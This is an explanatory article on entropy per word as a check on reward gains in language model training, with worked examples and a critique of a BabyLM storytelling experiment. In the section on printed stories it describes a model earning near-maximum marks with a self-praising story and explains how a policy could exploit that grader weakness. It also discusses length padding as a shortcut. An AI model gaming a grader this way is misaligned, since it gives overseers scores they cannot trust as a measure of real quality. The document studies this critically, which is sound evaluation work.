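# Entropy per word as a check on reward gains in language model training

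## What is entropy per word, and how is it computed?

Entropy per word measures how uncertain a language model is, on average, about each word it writes. It is zero if only one next word is possible at every step, and high if thousands are about equally likely. Researchers calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, so nobody has to read the text or judge its quality.

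Entropy per word is used in reward training, the stage in which developers adjust a model so that its text earns higher scores. A score may rise because the writing has improved, because the model now produces a different range of texts, or because it has settled on safe, predictable prose that the scorer happens to like. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write stories that a larger model graded, and looked at entropy per word to see whether a change in the range of outputs could explain the better grades. Whether the measure can show this depends first on how it is defined, since the term is used for several different quantities.

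### Next-token prediction and reward training

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where the next word might well be *blue*, *green* or *clear*, but not *refrigerator*. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats this with the longer text until it draws a special stop token or hits a length limit.

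Two common settings change how tokens are drawn. Temperature, written $T$, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. Top-p sampling drops the least likely tokens and draws only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both settings change the distribution's entropy, so an entropy figure is hard to interpret without them. The storytelling experiment set both to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

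A model first learns to predict the next token of a large body of existing text. Reward training comes later. The model, which researchers now call the policy, writes outputs for a prompt; a person, another model or a rule scores them; and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the model's parameters so that highly scored outputs become more probable. Pursuing the score alone can produce odd behaviour, as Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns users of its training library. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

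$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $r(y)$ is the score of an output $y$, $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are its probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. Hugging Face advises keeping it between 0 and 10.

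### The entropy of a single choice

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, $-\log p$. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and rarer tokens have more. Entropy is the surprisal one should expect before seeing which token comes:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model allows only four continuations of the Walden Pond sentence.

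| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal (nats) | Probability × surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| clear | 1/4 | 2 | 1.386 | 0.500 |
| green | 1/8 | 3 | 2.079 | 0.375 |
| still | 1/8 | 3 | 2.079 | 0.375 |
| Entropy | | | | 1.750 |

The entropy is 1.75 bits, or 1.213 nats. The maximum for four tokens is 2 bits, which occurs when all four are equally likely. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of *blue* to 73% and cuts the entropy to 1.19 bits, while a temperature of 2 raises it to 1.94 bits. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which tokens have them. If *blue* and *clear* swapped probabilities, the model would write a different sentence most of the time, but its entropy would still be 1.75 bits.

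### From one choice to a whole text

A model's probability for a whole output of $N$ tokens is the product of its probabilities for the single tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log p(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the surprisal of the text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Now average both sides over all the outputs that the model might write. The left side becomes the entropy of the distribution over whole outputs, or sequence entropy. On the right, take one position at a time and average first over the token at that position, holding the earlier text fixed. That inner average is the entropy of the next-token distribution at that point. What remains is an average over the possible earlier texts:

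$$H(Y) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[H(Y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

By the chain rule for entropy, the entropy of a whole story is the sum of the average entropies of its word choices. For example, a model might write two-word stories that begin with *dragons* or *kings* with equal probability. After *dragons*, it chooses evenly between two verbs, and after *kings*, only one verb is possible. The first word has 1 bit of entropy. The second has 1 bit after *dragons* and 0 after *kings*, for an average of 0.5 bits, so the total is 1.5 bits. Computing the entropy directly from the probabilities of the three possible stories (1/4, 1/4 and 1/2) also gives 1.5 bits.

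Real outputs vary in length, but the rule still holds if we count the stop token as a token and treat everything after it as certain, so that it adds zero entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) use this convention in *LLM Probability Concentration*, a study of how training narrows what models write. Dividing the sequence entropy by the number of tokens gives entropy per token, and dividing by the number of words gives entropy per word.

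Many papers report an exponential instead. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token of a given text. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* describe it as a kind of branching factor, equal to 1 for a model certain of every word and $V$ for a model that chooses uniformly among $V$ vocabulary words. Yang and colleagues reserve the term branching factor for the exponential of entropy per token in text that the model itself generates. They picture generation as a walk down a tree. A sequence entropy of $H$ nats corresponds to $e^{H}$ equally likely texts, and a regular tree of depth $N$ with that many endpoints has $e^{H/N}$ branches at each fork. The Walden Pond distribution has a branching factor of $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.4, which is the effective number of next tokens.

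### Two ways of estimating it

Nobody can compute the sequence entropy of a serious model directly. The storytelling models have a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens and write up to 90 of them, which makes more than $10^{378}$ possible token strings. Researchers instead draw $M$ outputs from the model and average over those, and they do it in one of two ways. One method sums over the whole vocabulary at every step, so that each position contributes its exact entropy:

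$$\hat H_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t} H\big(Y_t \mid y^{(i)}_{<t}\big)$$

The other looks only at the tokens that came up and averages their surprisals:

$$\hat H_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t} -\log p\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid y^{(i)}_{<t}\big)$$

By the chain rule, the full sum and the sampled version both have the sequence entropy as their expected value, but they differ in noise. At the Walden Pond fork, the full sum is 1.75 bits every time, while the sampled version is 1, 2 or 3 bits depending on the draw. The sampled version takes much less computation because it needs only one probability per step instead of the probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

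In long texts, the average sampled surprisal approaches the average exact entropy. At each step the sampled surprisal may be above or below the exact entropy, but the expected error is zero whatever came before. The errors are therefore uncorrelated across steps and their variances add, so the variance of the total grows in proportion to $N$, and the variance of the average per token shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Yang and colleagues prove this and check it on outputs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, where the spread of the sampled average falls quickly within the first ten tokens. The theorem guarantees agreement only within a single sampled text. If a model starts by choosing with equal probability between rigid verse at 1 bit per token and loose prose at 5, one long sample gives a very precise answer of about 1 or about 5. The right answer, for texts of equal length, is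 3, and estimating it requires many outputs, however long each one is.

The sampling formula above is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the entropy at any sample size, but a single estimate from few samples can be far off. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2025), which averages the surprisals of sampled words, calls such estimates unbiased and adds that more samples lower their variance. Yang and colleagues instead say that the method systematically underestimates entropy because it misses the long tail of rare tokens, and they show estimates that climb as the number of samples goes from 4 to 64. The surrogate they adopt for long outputs is also an average of sampled surprisals. To see how far off one estimate can be, suppose that one token has probability 0.99 and a thousand others share the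 remaining 0.01 equally. The entropy is 0.18 bits, nearly all of it from the rare tokens. Sixteen draws miss every rare token 85% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.014 bits, less than a tenth of the true value. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1.05 bits, almost six times too high.

Giulianelli, Opedal and Cotterell (2024), in *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing*, note that sampling estimates of this family are unbiased when one reports the average itself. Applying a curved function to the average introduces bias. With the exponential used to compute a branching factor, noise in the average makes the expected result too high.

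The full-vocabulary method reduces the noise by sampling the earlier text but summing exactly over the next token. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies it to the KL term in reward training and proves that the result is unbiased and has no more variance than plain sampling, but notes that the technique was not yet widely used in that field. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a model produces a given word. The choice of estimator matters less in reward training than these examples suggest, because the batches are large. The storytelling experiment scored batches of 360 stories, or up to 32,400 tokens, and averaged over neighbouring batches in its plots.

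### From tokens to words

A word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. If a model splits *goldfinch* into *gold* and *finch*, with surprisals of 8 and 3 bits, the word has a surprisal of 11 bits. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) convert token surprisals to word surprisals this way in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*.

The entropy of the next word at a given point in a text is harder to compute. A word can contain any number of tokens, so the sum over possible words is infinite. In *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) instead use the entropy of the next token, which they show is a lower bound. To measure how much this approximation misses, Clark and colleagues have GPT-2, a small older model, generate the next word 512 times in each context and average the surprisals. Their estimates are consistently higher than the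 next-token entropy. The relative gap is larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, so the approximation also distorts comparisons between kinds of words.

Most of this difficulty disappears when averaging over a whole text. By the chain rule, the total entropy is the same however the text is divided, so one can add up the token entropies and divide by the number of words. An 80-word story with 100 tokens and an average of 4 bits per token has 400 bits in total, or 5 bits per word. A small discrepancy remains because a model can sometimes spell the same word with two different token strings, and the token total includes uncertainty about which one it will use. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* cites evidence that models put relatively little probability on the unusual spellings.

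When outputs differ in length, their entropy per word can be averaged in two ways. Suppose one story has 20 words and 100 bits, and another has 80 words and 240 bits. Averaging the two per-word figures, 5 and 3, gives 4 bits per word, while dividing the total bits by the total words gives 3.4. Yang and colleagues use the first method, which counts a short output as heavily as a long one, whereas the second counts every word equally. Either is defensible, but a comparison across a training run has to use the same method throughout, especially if the stories are getting longer.

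### What training software logs as "entropy"

Researchers often take the entropy figure from a training log, where its label can be misleading. The storytelling experiment used TRL, Hugging Face's library for reward training. TRL's documentation page, *PPO Trainer*, defines the logged metric `objective/entropy` as `(-logprobs).sum(1).mean()`. This code sums the negative log-probabilities of the sampled tokens in each response, then averages the totals over the batch. The result is the sampled estimate of sequence entropy, in nats per response, but the page describes it as a "token-level entropy proxy". The 2024 page, *PPOv2 Trainer*, described it only as the mean entropy of the policy.

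A user who read that as a per-token figure would see entropy rise whenever responses got longer. At a steady 3 nats per token, the logged value is 90 nats for a 30-token response and 240 for an 80-token response. Only dividing by the number of tokens or words removes this effect. The same trainer also logs `policy/entropy_avg`, an average computed from the full next-token distributions during policy updates. According to Hugging Face, TRL's trainer for GRPO, another reward-training algorithm, logs an average over token predictions as `entropy`. So "entropy" from two runs in the same library can differ in scale by a factor of the response length. Mayer Martins and colleagues plot entropy per word without giving a formula, so it is unclear which logged quantity they started from and how they divided it.

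### Three quantities with one name

"The entropy of a text" can refer to three different things. The one defined so far is the model's uncertainty as it generates the text. This is a property of the model and its sampling settings, and the finished text is only a sample used to estimate it.

Another measure is the surprisal of a text under a model that did not write it. Verma and colleagues score human-written newspaper articles with GPT-2 and call the trend of the result the "entropy rate", noting that information theory uses that term differently. The value depends heavily on the scoring model. In lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course, Alex Lascarides scores one seven-word sentence with two simple models. A model based only on how common each word is gives about 11 bits per word, and a model that also takes the previous word into account gives about 6.

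The third is the entropy of word frequencies, which is computed by counting how often each word occurs in a finished text, ignoring order. The course page *Perplexity* does this for *Frankenstein*, which has roughly 7,000 distinct words, and gets 9.3 bits per word. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) derives a formula for this quantity from Zipf's law, the rule that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The formula predicts 8.05 nats, or 11.6 bits, for a collection of newsgroup posts. The paper also finds that the measured value changes as the tokens get longer, so frequency entropies are comparable only between texts split into the same units.

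The three measures would give different results for a model that had memorised *Frankenstein* and could write nothing else. Its uncertainty while writing would be zero. The word frequencies of its output would still have an entropy of 9.3 bits, even if the words were shuffled. A second model that had never seen the novel would give its words moderately low probabilities on average, and much lower ones if they were shuffled. Someone checking whether reward training has narrowed a model would therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on the measure, and only the first measure responds directly to a change in the model's probabilities.

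The first two do meet in the KL penalty. Splitting the logarithm in its definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] - H(\pi)$$

which is the expected surprisal of the policy's text under the reference model, minus the policy's own sequence entropy. If the stories cost 400 bits each under the reference model and the policy's entropy is 391, the divergence is 9 bits, or 6.2 nats. A fixed divergence is thus compatible with many levels of entropy, and a log of one cannot stand in for a log of the other.

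### The inference behind the check

The argument from entropy per word to the source of a reward gain has this form:

1. If the reward had risen because the model produces a wider range of outputs, entropy per word would have risen.
2. If the reward had risen because the text became more predictable, entropy per word would have fallen.
3. Entropy per word did not move.
4. So neither a wider range of outputs nor more predictable text explains the gain.

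The argument is valid and has some intuitive appeal. In the Walden Pond example, swapping the probabilities of *clear* and *blue* would earn more reward from a scorer who preferred *clear*, but the entropy would stay at 1.75 bits. Such a gain comes from changing which words the model favours without changing how widely it spreads probability across them, so one would expect entropy to stay flat.

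The conclusion depends entirely on the premises. The first two are claims about how the measure responds to changes in writing, and the definitions above do not establish them. They also assume that only one change happens at a time. If a model became freer in its plots and more formulaic in its phrasing, the average could stay flat. The third premise is a matter of degree, because small differences per word add up over a text. A fall of 0.1 bits per word could easily look like no change on a plot whose axis runs over several bits, but across an 80-word story it removes 8 bits of sequence entropy, which divides the effective number of stories by $2^8$, or 256.

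The conclusion rules out two explanations for the reward gain, but it doesn't show that the writing got better. Other explanations remain possible, including any trick that raises the score without changing the model's average uncertainty.

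## What did the check show in the storytelling experiment?

In the storytelling study, Mayer Martins and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could learn from less text if it also received feedback on its writing, as children do. They discuss entropy per word only in a footnote and a short appendix, but they make a substantial claim in the footnote, that the improvements in storytelling "cannot simply be attributed to changes in output diversity".

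The study was an entry in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears while growing up. In 2025 the organisers added a track in which a small model could learn from a larger model's responses. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the storytelling model won that track, averaging 37.6 across the competition's tests against 37.3 for the organisers' baseline. It also reports that learning by interaction does not yet work as well as ordinary pretraining.

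### One student, one teacher and one opening

The student was GPT-2 small, an older design with 124 million parameters. Mayer Martins and colleagues pretrained it in ten passes over 90 million words of child-directed speech, conversation, film subtitles, out-of-copyright books and simple encyclopedia articles. They saved copies during this single run and began reward training from six of them, taken after 20, 50, 90, 200, 500 and 900 million words.

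Every story began from the same prompt, which introduced "a long, magical tale" and then began it with "Once upon a time, in a faraway land,". The student continued it for up to 90 tokens. During reward training, each of the six models wrote 331,200 stories in 920 batches of 360. The stories averaged roughly 60 words, for a total of about 20 million words per model.

The teacher was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. It gave each story three whole-number scores from 0 to 3, for readability, narrative coherence and creativity. In its written rubric, for instance, a 3 for readability meant correct grammar, and a 1 for creativity meant "mostly predictable". Its instructions were also to be nice and to give three zeros to anything shorter than a full sentence.

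The reward combined the teacher's total score with a bonus for length:

$$R = \frac{S/9 + 0.4\,(W/100)}{1.4} + r_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the three scores and ranges from 0 to 9, $W$ is the number of words in the story, 0.4 is the weight of the length bonus, and $r_{\text{KL}}$ is the penalty for moving away from the pretrained student. A 76-word story that scores 8 out of 9 earns $(8/9 + 0.4 \times 0.76)/1.4$, or 0.85, before the penalty.

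At these settings, one extra point from the teacher adds as much to the reward as 28 extra words. Because most stories scored poorly, length matters more than a weight of 0.4 may suggest. After reward training, the model that had read 90 million words averaged 2.3 points, which contributes 0.18 to the reward, while a 60-word story gets 0.17 for length alone. A rise in the total reward could come almost as easily from longer stories as from better ones, so score and length need to be examined separately.

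### What happened to scores and length

All six models wrote longer stories after reward training, but the teacher's scores depended heavily on how much text the model was pretrained on. The 20-million-word model learned to write long stories but still scored close to zero. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that a model needs somewhere between 20 and 50 million words of pretraining before it can use the feedback. The 90- and 200-million-word models improved most. The 900-million-word model gained less, but after training it had the highest scores and the shortest stories, which the researchers take as a sign that it relied least on length as a shortcut.

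Coherence and creativity scores rose more than readability scores, which rarely reached 2 even for the 900-million-word model. This fits the results on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. The 900-million-word model scored 77.52% before reward training and 77.53% after it.

The study's headline result equates 1 million words of interaction with 410 million words of pretraining, because after reward training the 90-million-word model outscored the 500-million-word model that had received no feedback. The 1 million words appear to be the teacher's marks, since three numbers for each of 331,200 stories come to 993,600. The feedback is small by that count, but reward training took 20 GPU hours per model, while pretraining on all 900 million words took less than 10.

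The comparison also favours the trained model, because only that model had been trained on this exact prompt with Llama's scores, and Llama also graded the final stories. Longer stories would also have raised its score, because the rubric gives zero for coherence to a story that is too short. But length cannot be the whole explanation, or the 20-million-word model would have improved as well.

The average score of 2.3 appears to be out of 9 rather than 3, because the plot of entropy against teacher score has a score axis that runs from 0 to about 0.3, as it would if totals of up to 2.7 had been divided by 9. If so, the model averaged less than one point per criterion, meaning that the stories had improved from a very low level but were still confused and ungrammatical under the rubric.

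The 900-million-word model also improved on entity tracking, a test that doesn't depend on Llama's assessment. Its score for following which objects are in which box as they are moved rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from practice in keeping track of characters and objects in stories. This is plausible, but the effect is small. The test offers five answers, so guessing gives 20%, and the study's two baseline models differ by 3.4 points, more than the 2.8-point gain. Charpentier and colleagues also found that entity-tracking scores fluctuated considerably during the training of many BabyLM models, so a repeat of the run could easily give a different figure.

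### The entropy result

The appendix plots entropy per word for all six models against story length and teacher score. Mayer Martins and colleagues report that entropy rises slightly at the start of reward training and then stays mostly constant, with no substantial correlation with length or score. The amount of pretraining has a much stronger influence on entropy. They base their conclusion about output diversity on these results.

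Entropy per word differed clearly between models pretrained on different amounts of text. This supports using it as a check, since a measure that never changed would be useless. There is also some evidence that it does not simply track story length. In the 500- and 900-million-word models, stories became shorter for a while in the middle of training and then longer again, and the paper reports no matching swing in entropy.

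But "little change" here is relative to the differences between models whose amounts of pretraining vary by up to a factor of 45. Those differences set the scale of the plot, and a shift that looks small beside them may still be large over a whole story. The paper gives neither the size of the early rise nor a correlation coefficient.

The small rise in entropy, its only movement, also seems to have come during the first 100,000 stories, when scores and lengths grew fastest. The plots have no time axis and mark only the start and end of each path, so it is hard to tell how closely the rise and the gains coincide. The small rise probably did not cause the better scores, but the data as presented can't rule out some connection.

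There was also a limit on how far entropy could move. The KL divergence from the pretrained model climbed early in training, then levelled off at about 6, where the algorithm held it by automatically adjusting the penalty. Older trainer code in Hugging Face's TRL library sums the divergence over each response before averaging. If the plot shows that quantity, the trained model was only about 6 nats per story from the pretrained model, or 0.1 nats per word, which limits how much entropy could change, whatever happened to the writing.

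### How did they compute it?

Neither the September 2025 preprint nor the November proceedings version gives a formula or unit for entropy per word. The paper's list of what the team recorded during reward training includes stories, lengths, scores and KL divergence, but not entropy. *Model Card for the Preference Optimization Interaction Baseline*, by Mayer Martins, Bashir and Khalid, documents the pretrained student's settings and test results but does not mention entropy.

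The experiment used TRL 0.9.4, and the entropy values most likely come from its automatic log. The older trainer code, like the current code, records both the total entropy per story and the average per token. Dividing the total by the number of words would give a true entropy per word, but someone who uses "word" loosely might plot the average per token directly.

One printed story has 82 words and another has 63. Both break off mid-sentence, so they almost certainly reached the limit of 90 tokens, which would mean 1.10 tokens per word for the first and 1.43 for the second. If both had an entropy of 4 nats per token, their entropies per word would be 4.4 and 5.7 nats. The axis of the published plot is marked at 4 and 5, so a difference in word choice and punctuation alone could move a story across most of the visible range.

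The missing unit also affects how varied the stories seem, though not whether a curve is flat. A value of 4 to 5 per word corresponds to 16 to 32 equally likely next words if the unit is bits, and 55 to 148 if it is nats, which the library uses.

### What a flat curve says about the range of stories

The authors' inference is stronger than it would be in most reward training because the experiment uses a single prompt. With many prompts, a model could come to give similar answers to all of them while its uncertainty about each answer stayed the same, and the average entropy over prompts would not reveal this. Here there is only one prompt, so the sequence entropy describes the whole range of stories the model may write.

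The reported measure, though, was entropy per word rather than sequence entropy, and the stories were getting longer. Suppose entropy stays at 4.5 nats per word while the average story grows from 50 words to 75. Sequence entropy then rises from 225 nats to 337.5, which multiplies the effective number of possible stories by roughly $10^{49}$, even though the constant entropy per word suggests that diversity did not change.

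Dividing by length is defensible, because a longer text has more places where it can vary, and few readers would call a model more inventive merely for writing more. But the flat curve then supports only the claim that the model was about as uncertain over each word as before. The range of stories could still have narrowed, and the paper does not specify whether "output diversity" refers to uncertainty per word or to the range of stories.

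The experiment's design also ruled out the most direct way diversity could explain the scores, even without the entropy measurement. The teacher read one story at a time and never compared it with another, so a wider range of stories could not by itself have raised the average. The average rises only if probability moves towards stories that score well individually.

Two indirect explanations for the reward gain remain. Looser word choice might have made individual stories look more creative to the teacher, or the model might have concentrated on a smaller set of stories it could write well. The flat entropy curve is some evidence against both, provided the change would have affected most words. It is weaker evidence against a narrowing of plots or subjects, because a model can tell the same story in many wordings and keep its entropy per word high.

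Repeating the experiment with other random seeds would make the result more convincing. The paper reports only one seed, 42, so each amount of pretraining has a single reward-training run. The error bars for score and length show how much batches varied within a run, not how much separate runs would differ. The six models behaved similarly, which is somewhat reassuring, but they all came from the same pretraining run and had the same prompt and teacher.

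### What the printed stories add

Mayer Martins and colleagues print eight stories, four from the 90-million-word model and four from the 900-million-word model. For each model, they give the highest-reward story and three chosen at random, one each from the first, middle and last third of training.

| Pretraining (million words) | Story number | Words | Readability, coherence, creativity | Reward | Last words |
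|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (best) | 318,619 | 82 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.71 | "a dragon doing her best at it" |
| 90 | 43,434 | 25 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.07 | "Mr. March reppainted." |
| 90 | 217,857 | 67 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.43 | "not to have been a party," |
| 90 | 321,361 | 71 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.52 | "the audit that she had" |
| 900 (best) | 8,821 | 76 | 2, 3, 3 | 0.85 | "all a mistake and wonder" |
| 900 | 43,434 | 76 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.61 | "but had always a" |
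| 900 | 217,857 | 63 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.26 | "a young bird devouring li" |
| 900 | 321,361 | 67 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.27 | "In the same" |

The best story from the 900-million-word model has no characters or events. It mentions a fairy tale, includes the words "you have told us a great story", and then mentions one "that made a great deal of sense". The word "story" occurs five times in 76 words. Llama gave the text full marks for coherence and creativity, and the authors remark that it appeals directly to the teacher's evaluation.

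This text shows a weakness in the teacher, which can give nearly the maximum reward to writing that praises itself. A policy could learn to exploit that weakness without changing its entropy per word, by replacing sentences about kings and dragons with equally unpredictable sentences about how good the story is. But this text should not be attributed to reward training, because it came in the 25th of 920 batches, when the model had changed little, and the best of 331,200 attempts is bound to be unusual.

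The other samples also raise doubts about the marks. Seven of the eight stories end mid-sentence. Under the rubric, a story must be "not cut off" to score 2 for coherence, yet four of the seven received a 2 or a 3. The 90-million-word model's best story, in which the moon "was not frightened of telling her story", got the top mark for creativity but only 1 for readability. Whether such a sentence is imaginative or garbled depends on what one means by creativity, and Llama may score it differently than a human reader would.

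The authors refined the instructions to discourage shortcuts, and they chose the largest of three permitted Llama models because its scores agreed best with their own impressions of the stories. But they don't report measuring how well its scores agree with human readers' judgments, and they suggest human annotation as a way to strengthen the work. Without it, the experiment is stronger evidence that Llama's scores rose than that the stories improved.

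The eight randomly drawn stories are too few to show whether self-praising stories became common. The three from the 900-million-word model are far too few to show a trend. Their scores fall from 5 points to 1 and stay there, although that model's average score rose during training.

A better test is possible because Mayer Martins and colleagues have released all the stories, nearly two million across the six models. They leave the study of content, vocabulary and syntax to future work. Since every story answers the same prompt, someone could take the first and last thousand from each model and count repeated plots, shared phrases and references to "a great story". These counts would measure between-output diversity directly and show whether the model had learned to flatter its teacher.

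## What can move the number when the writing has not changed?

Entropy per word can change even when the writing has not, because it also depends on output length, the sampling method, the text before each token and how much of the distribution a researcher can see. These effects are often far larger than 0.1 bits per word, a difference that already matters over a whole story. They can also cancel a real change, so a flat entropy curve is evidence of unchanged variety only if these effects are small.

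### Length and the two averages

Reward training often lengthens outputs, as it did in the storytelling experiment. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, treat the stopping point as part of what a model is uncertain about. Their measure, Canopy Entropy, adds up the next-token entropies along an output, with the stop token as one of the options at every step, and averages the total over outputs and prompts:

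$$\mathrm{CE}^{*} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H(Z_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right] = H(N \mid x) + H(Y \mid N, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $N$ is the length of the output and $Z_t$ is the next token or the stop token. For a single prompt, the total is the sequence entropy. The right-hand side splits it into uncertainty about the output's length and uncertainty about its content given that length. A model that could only repeat "the king slept" a random number of times would have all its entropy in the first term.

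Dividing this total by length gives a rate, which can be averaged by weighting every token equally (the per-token average) or every output equally (the per-output average). Cheng and colleagues call the exponential of the per-token average "generation perplexity", while the exponential of the per-output average is the branching factor.

Entropy per word can change with the averaging method even when the writing has not changed. For example, suppose a model writes two kinds of essay equally often. Short essays have two words, each drawn evenly from 100 candidates, and long essays have ten words, each drawn evenly from two. A short essay has 6.64 bits per word and a long one has 1 bit, so the per-output average is 3.82 bits, or about 14 effective choices per word. For the per-token average, the mean content of an essay is 11.64 bits, and the choice between the two lengths adds 1 bit. Dividing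 the total of 12.64 bits by the mean length of six words gives 2.11 bits per word, or about four effective choices.

The two averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose training lengthens the short essays to four words and narrows each word choice in them from 100 candidates to 80, while the long essays stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short essays | 2 words, 100 candidates each | 4 words, 80 candidates each |
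| Long essays | 10 words, 2 candidates each | 10 words, 2 candidates each |
| Per-output average (bits per word) | 3.82 | 3.66 |
| Per-token average (bits per word) | 2.11 | 2.66 |

Two researchers could report opposite changes in the model's predictability if they used different averages. Mayer Martins and colleagues do not specify which average they plotted.

Cheng and colleagues also measured entropy in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They sampled 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts in mathematics, coding, sentence completion and storytelling. Entropy per token was lower after tuning in all 12 combinations of model and task. For Gemma-3-12B's stories, it fell from 2.08 to 0.80 nats, but total entropy per story rose by 29%. The figures imply that the average story grew from about 330 to about 1,120 tokens, which more than offset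 the drop in entropy per token.

Entropy per token varied with output length, and the relationship differed between base and tuned models. In the base models' stories, longer outputs had lower entropy per token, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.27. After tuning, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to +0.16, and across all tasks they rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The same increase in length could therefore lower the average for a base model and barely affect it for a tuned one. The storytelling students started as base models, so their longer stories might have lowered entropy per word. If so, the flat curve could hide a rise in uncertainty among stories of the same length.

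The storytelling experiment also limited outputs to 90 tokens, while Cheng and colleagues allowed 4,000. At most 4.3% of Cheng and colleagues' outputs reached their limit in any setting. Most of the printed stories reached the 90-token limit, so the storytelling experiment could measure little of the students' uncertainty about when to stop.

### Position and sampling settings

Length matters partly because entropy changes over the course of a text. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor over every five tokens and found that it usually fell as the output went on, in both base and aligned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. To test whether the models' own earlier text caused the decline, they replaced that text with random tokens partway through. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the models continued.

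When entropy falls over the course of an output, longer outputs have a lower average even if the entropy at each position stays the same. For example, a model might have 5 bits per token over the first 30 tokens and 4 bits over the next 60. Its average is 5 bits for outputs of 30 tokens and 4.33 bits for outputs of 90.

How steeply entropy falls seems to depend on the sampling temperature. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had the base version of Llama 3.1 70B continue 20 passages of web text at several temperatures. The model's entropy stayed roughly flat along the text at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high one. They found a likely reason by adding single tokens to a fixed context. Entropy tended to drop after a token less surprising than the model's distribution implied, and to rise after a more surprising one. A low temperature picks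 likely tokens more often than the model's probabilities warrant, so the small drops add up.

Truncated sampling should have a similar effect because it also removes unlikely tokens. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the top 90% of the probability, and Cheng and colleagues from the 100 likeliest tokens. When Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment with the 5,000 likeliest, the correlation between length and entropy in the base models' stories went from −0.27 to −0.06 for Qwen, from −0.17 to −0.03 for Gemma and from −0.24 to +0.20 for Llama. The larger cut-off changed both the sampled text and the entropy calculation, so the cause is uncertain, but truncation probably explains some of the reported decline in entropy with length. The storytelling experiment used temperature 1 and no truncation, so a large position effect is less likely there.

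The cut-off also changes the level of entropy, by very different amounts for different models. These are the per-token averages for storytelling, converted from the generation perplexities that Cheng and colleagues report:

| Model | Top 100 tokens (nats) | Top 5,000 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 1.08 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-3-12B, base | 2.08 | 2.46 |
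| Gemma-3-12B, tuned | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 0.82 | 0.85 |

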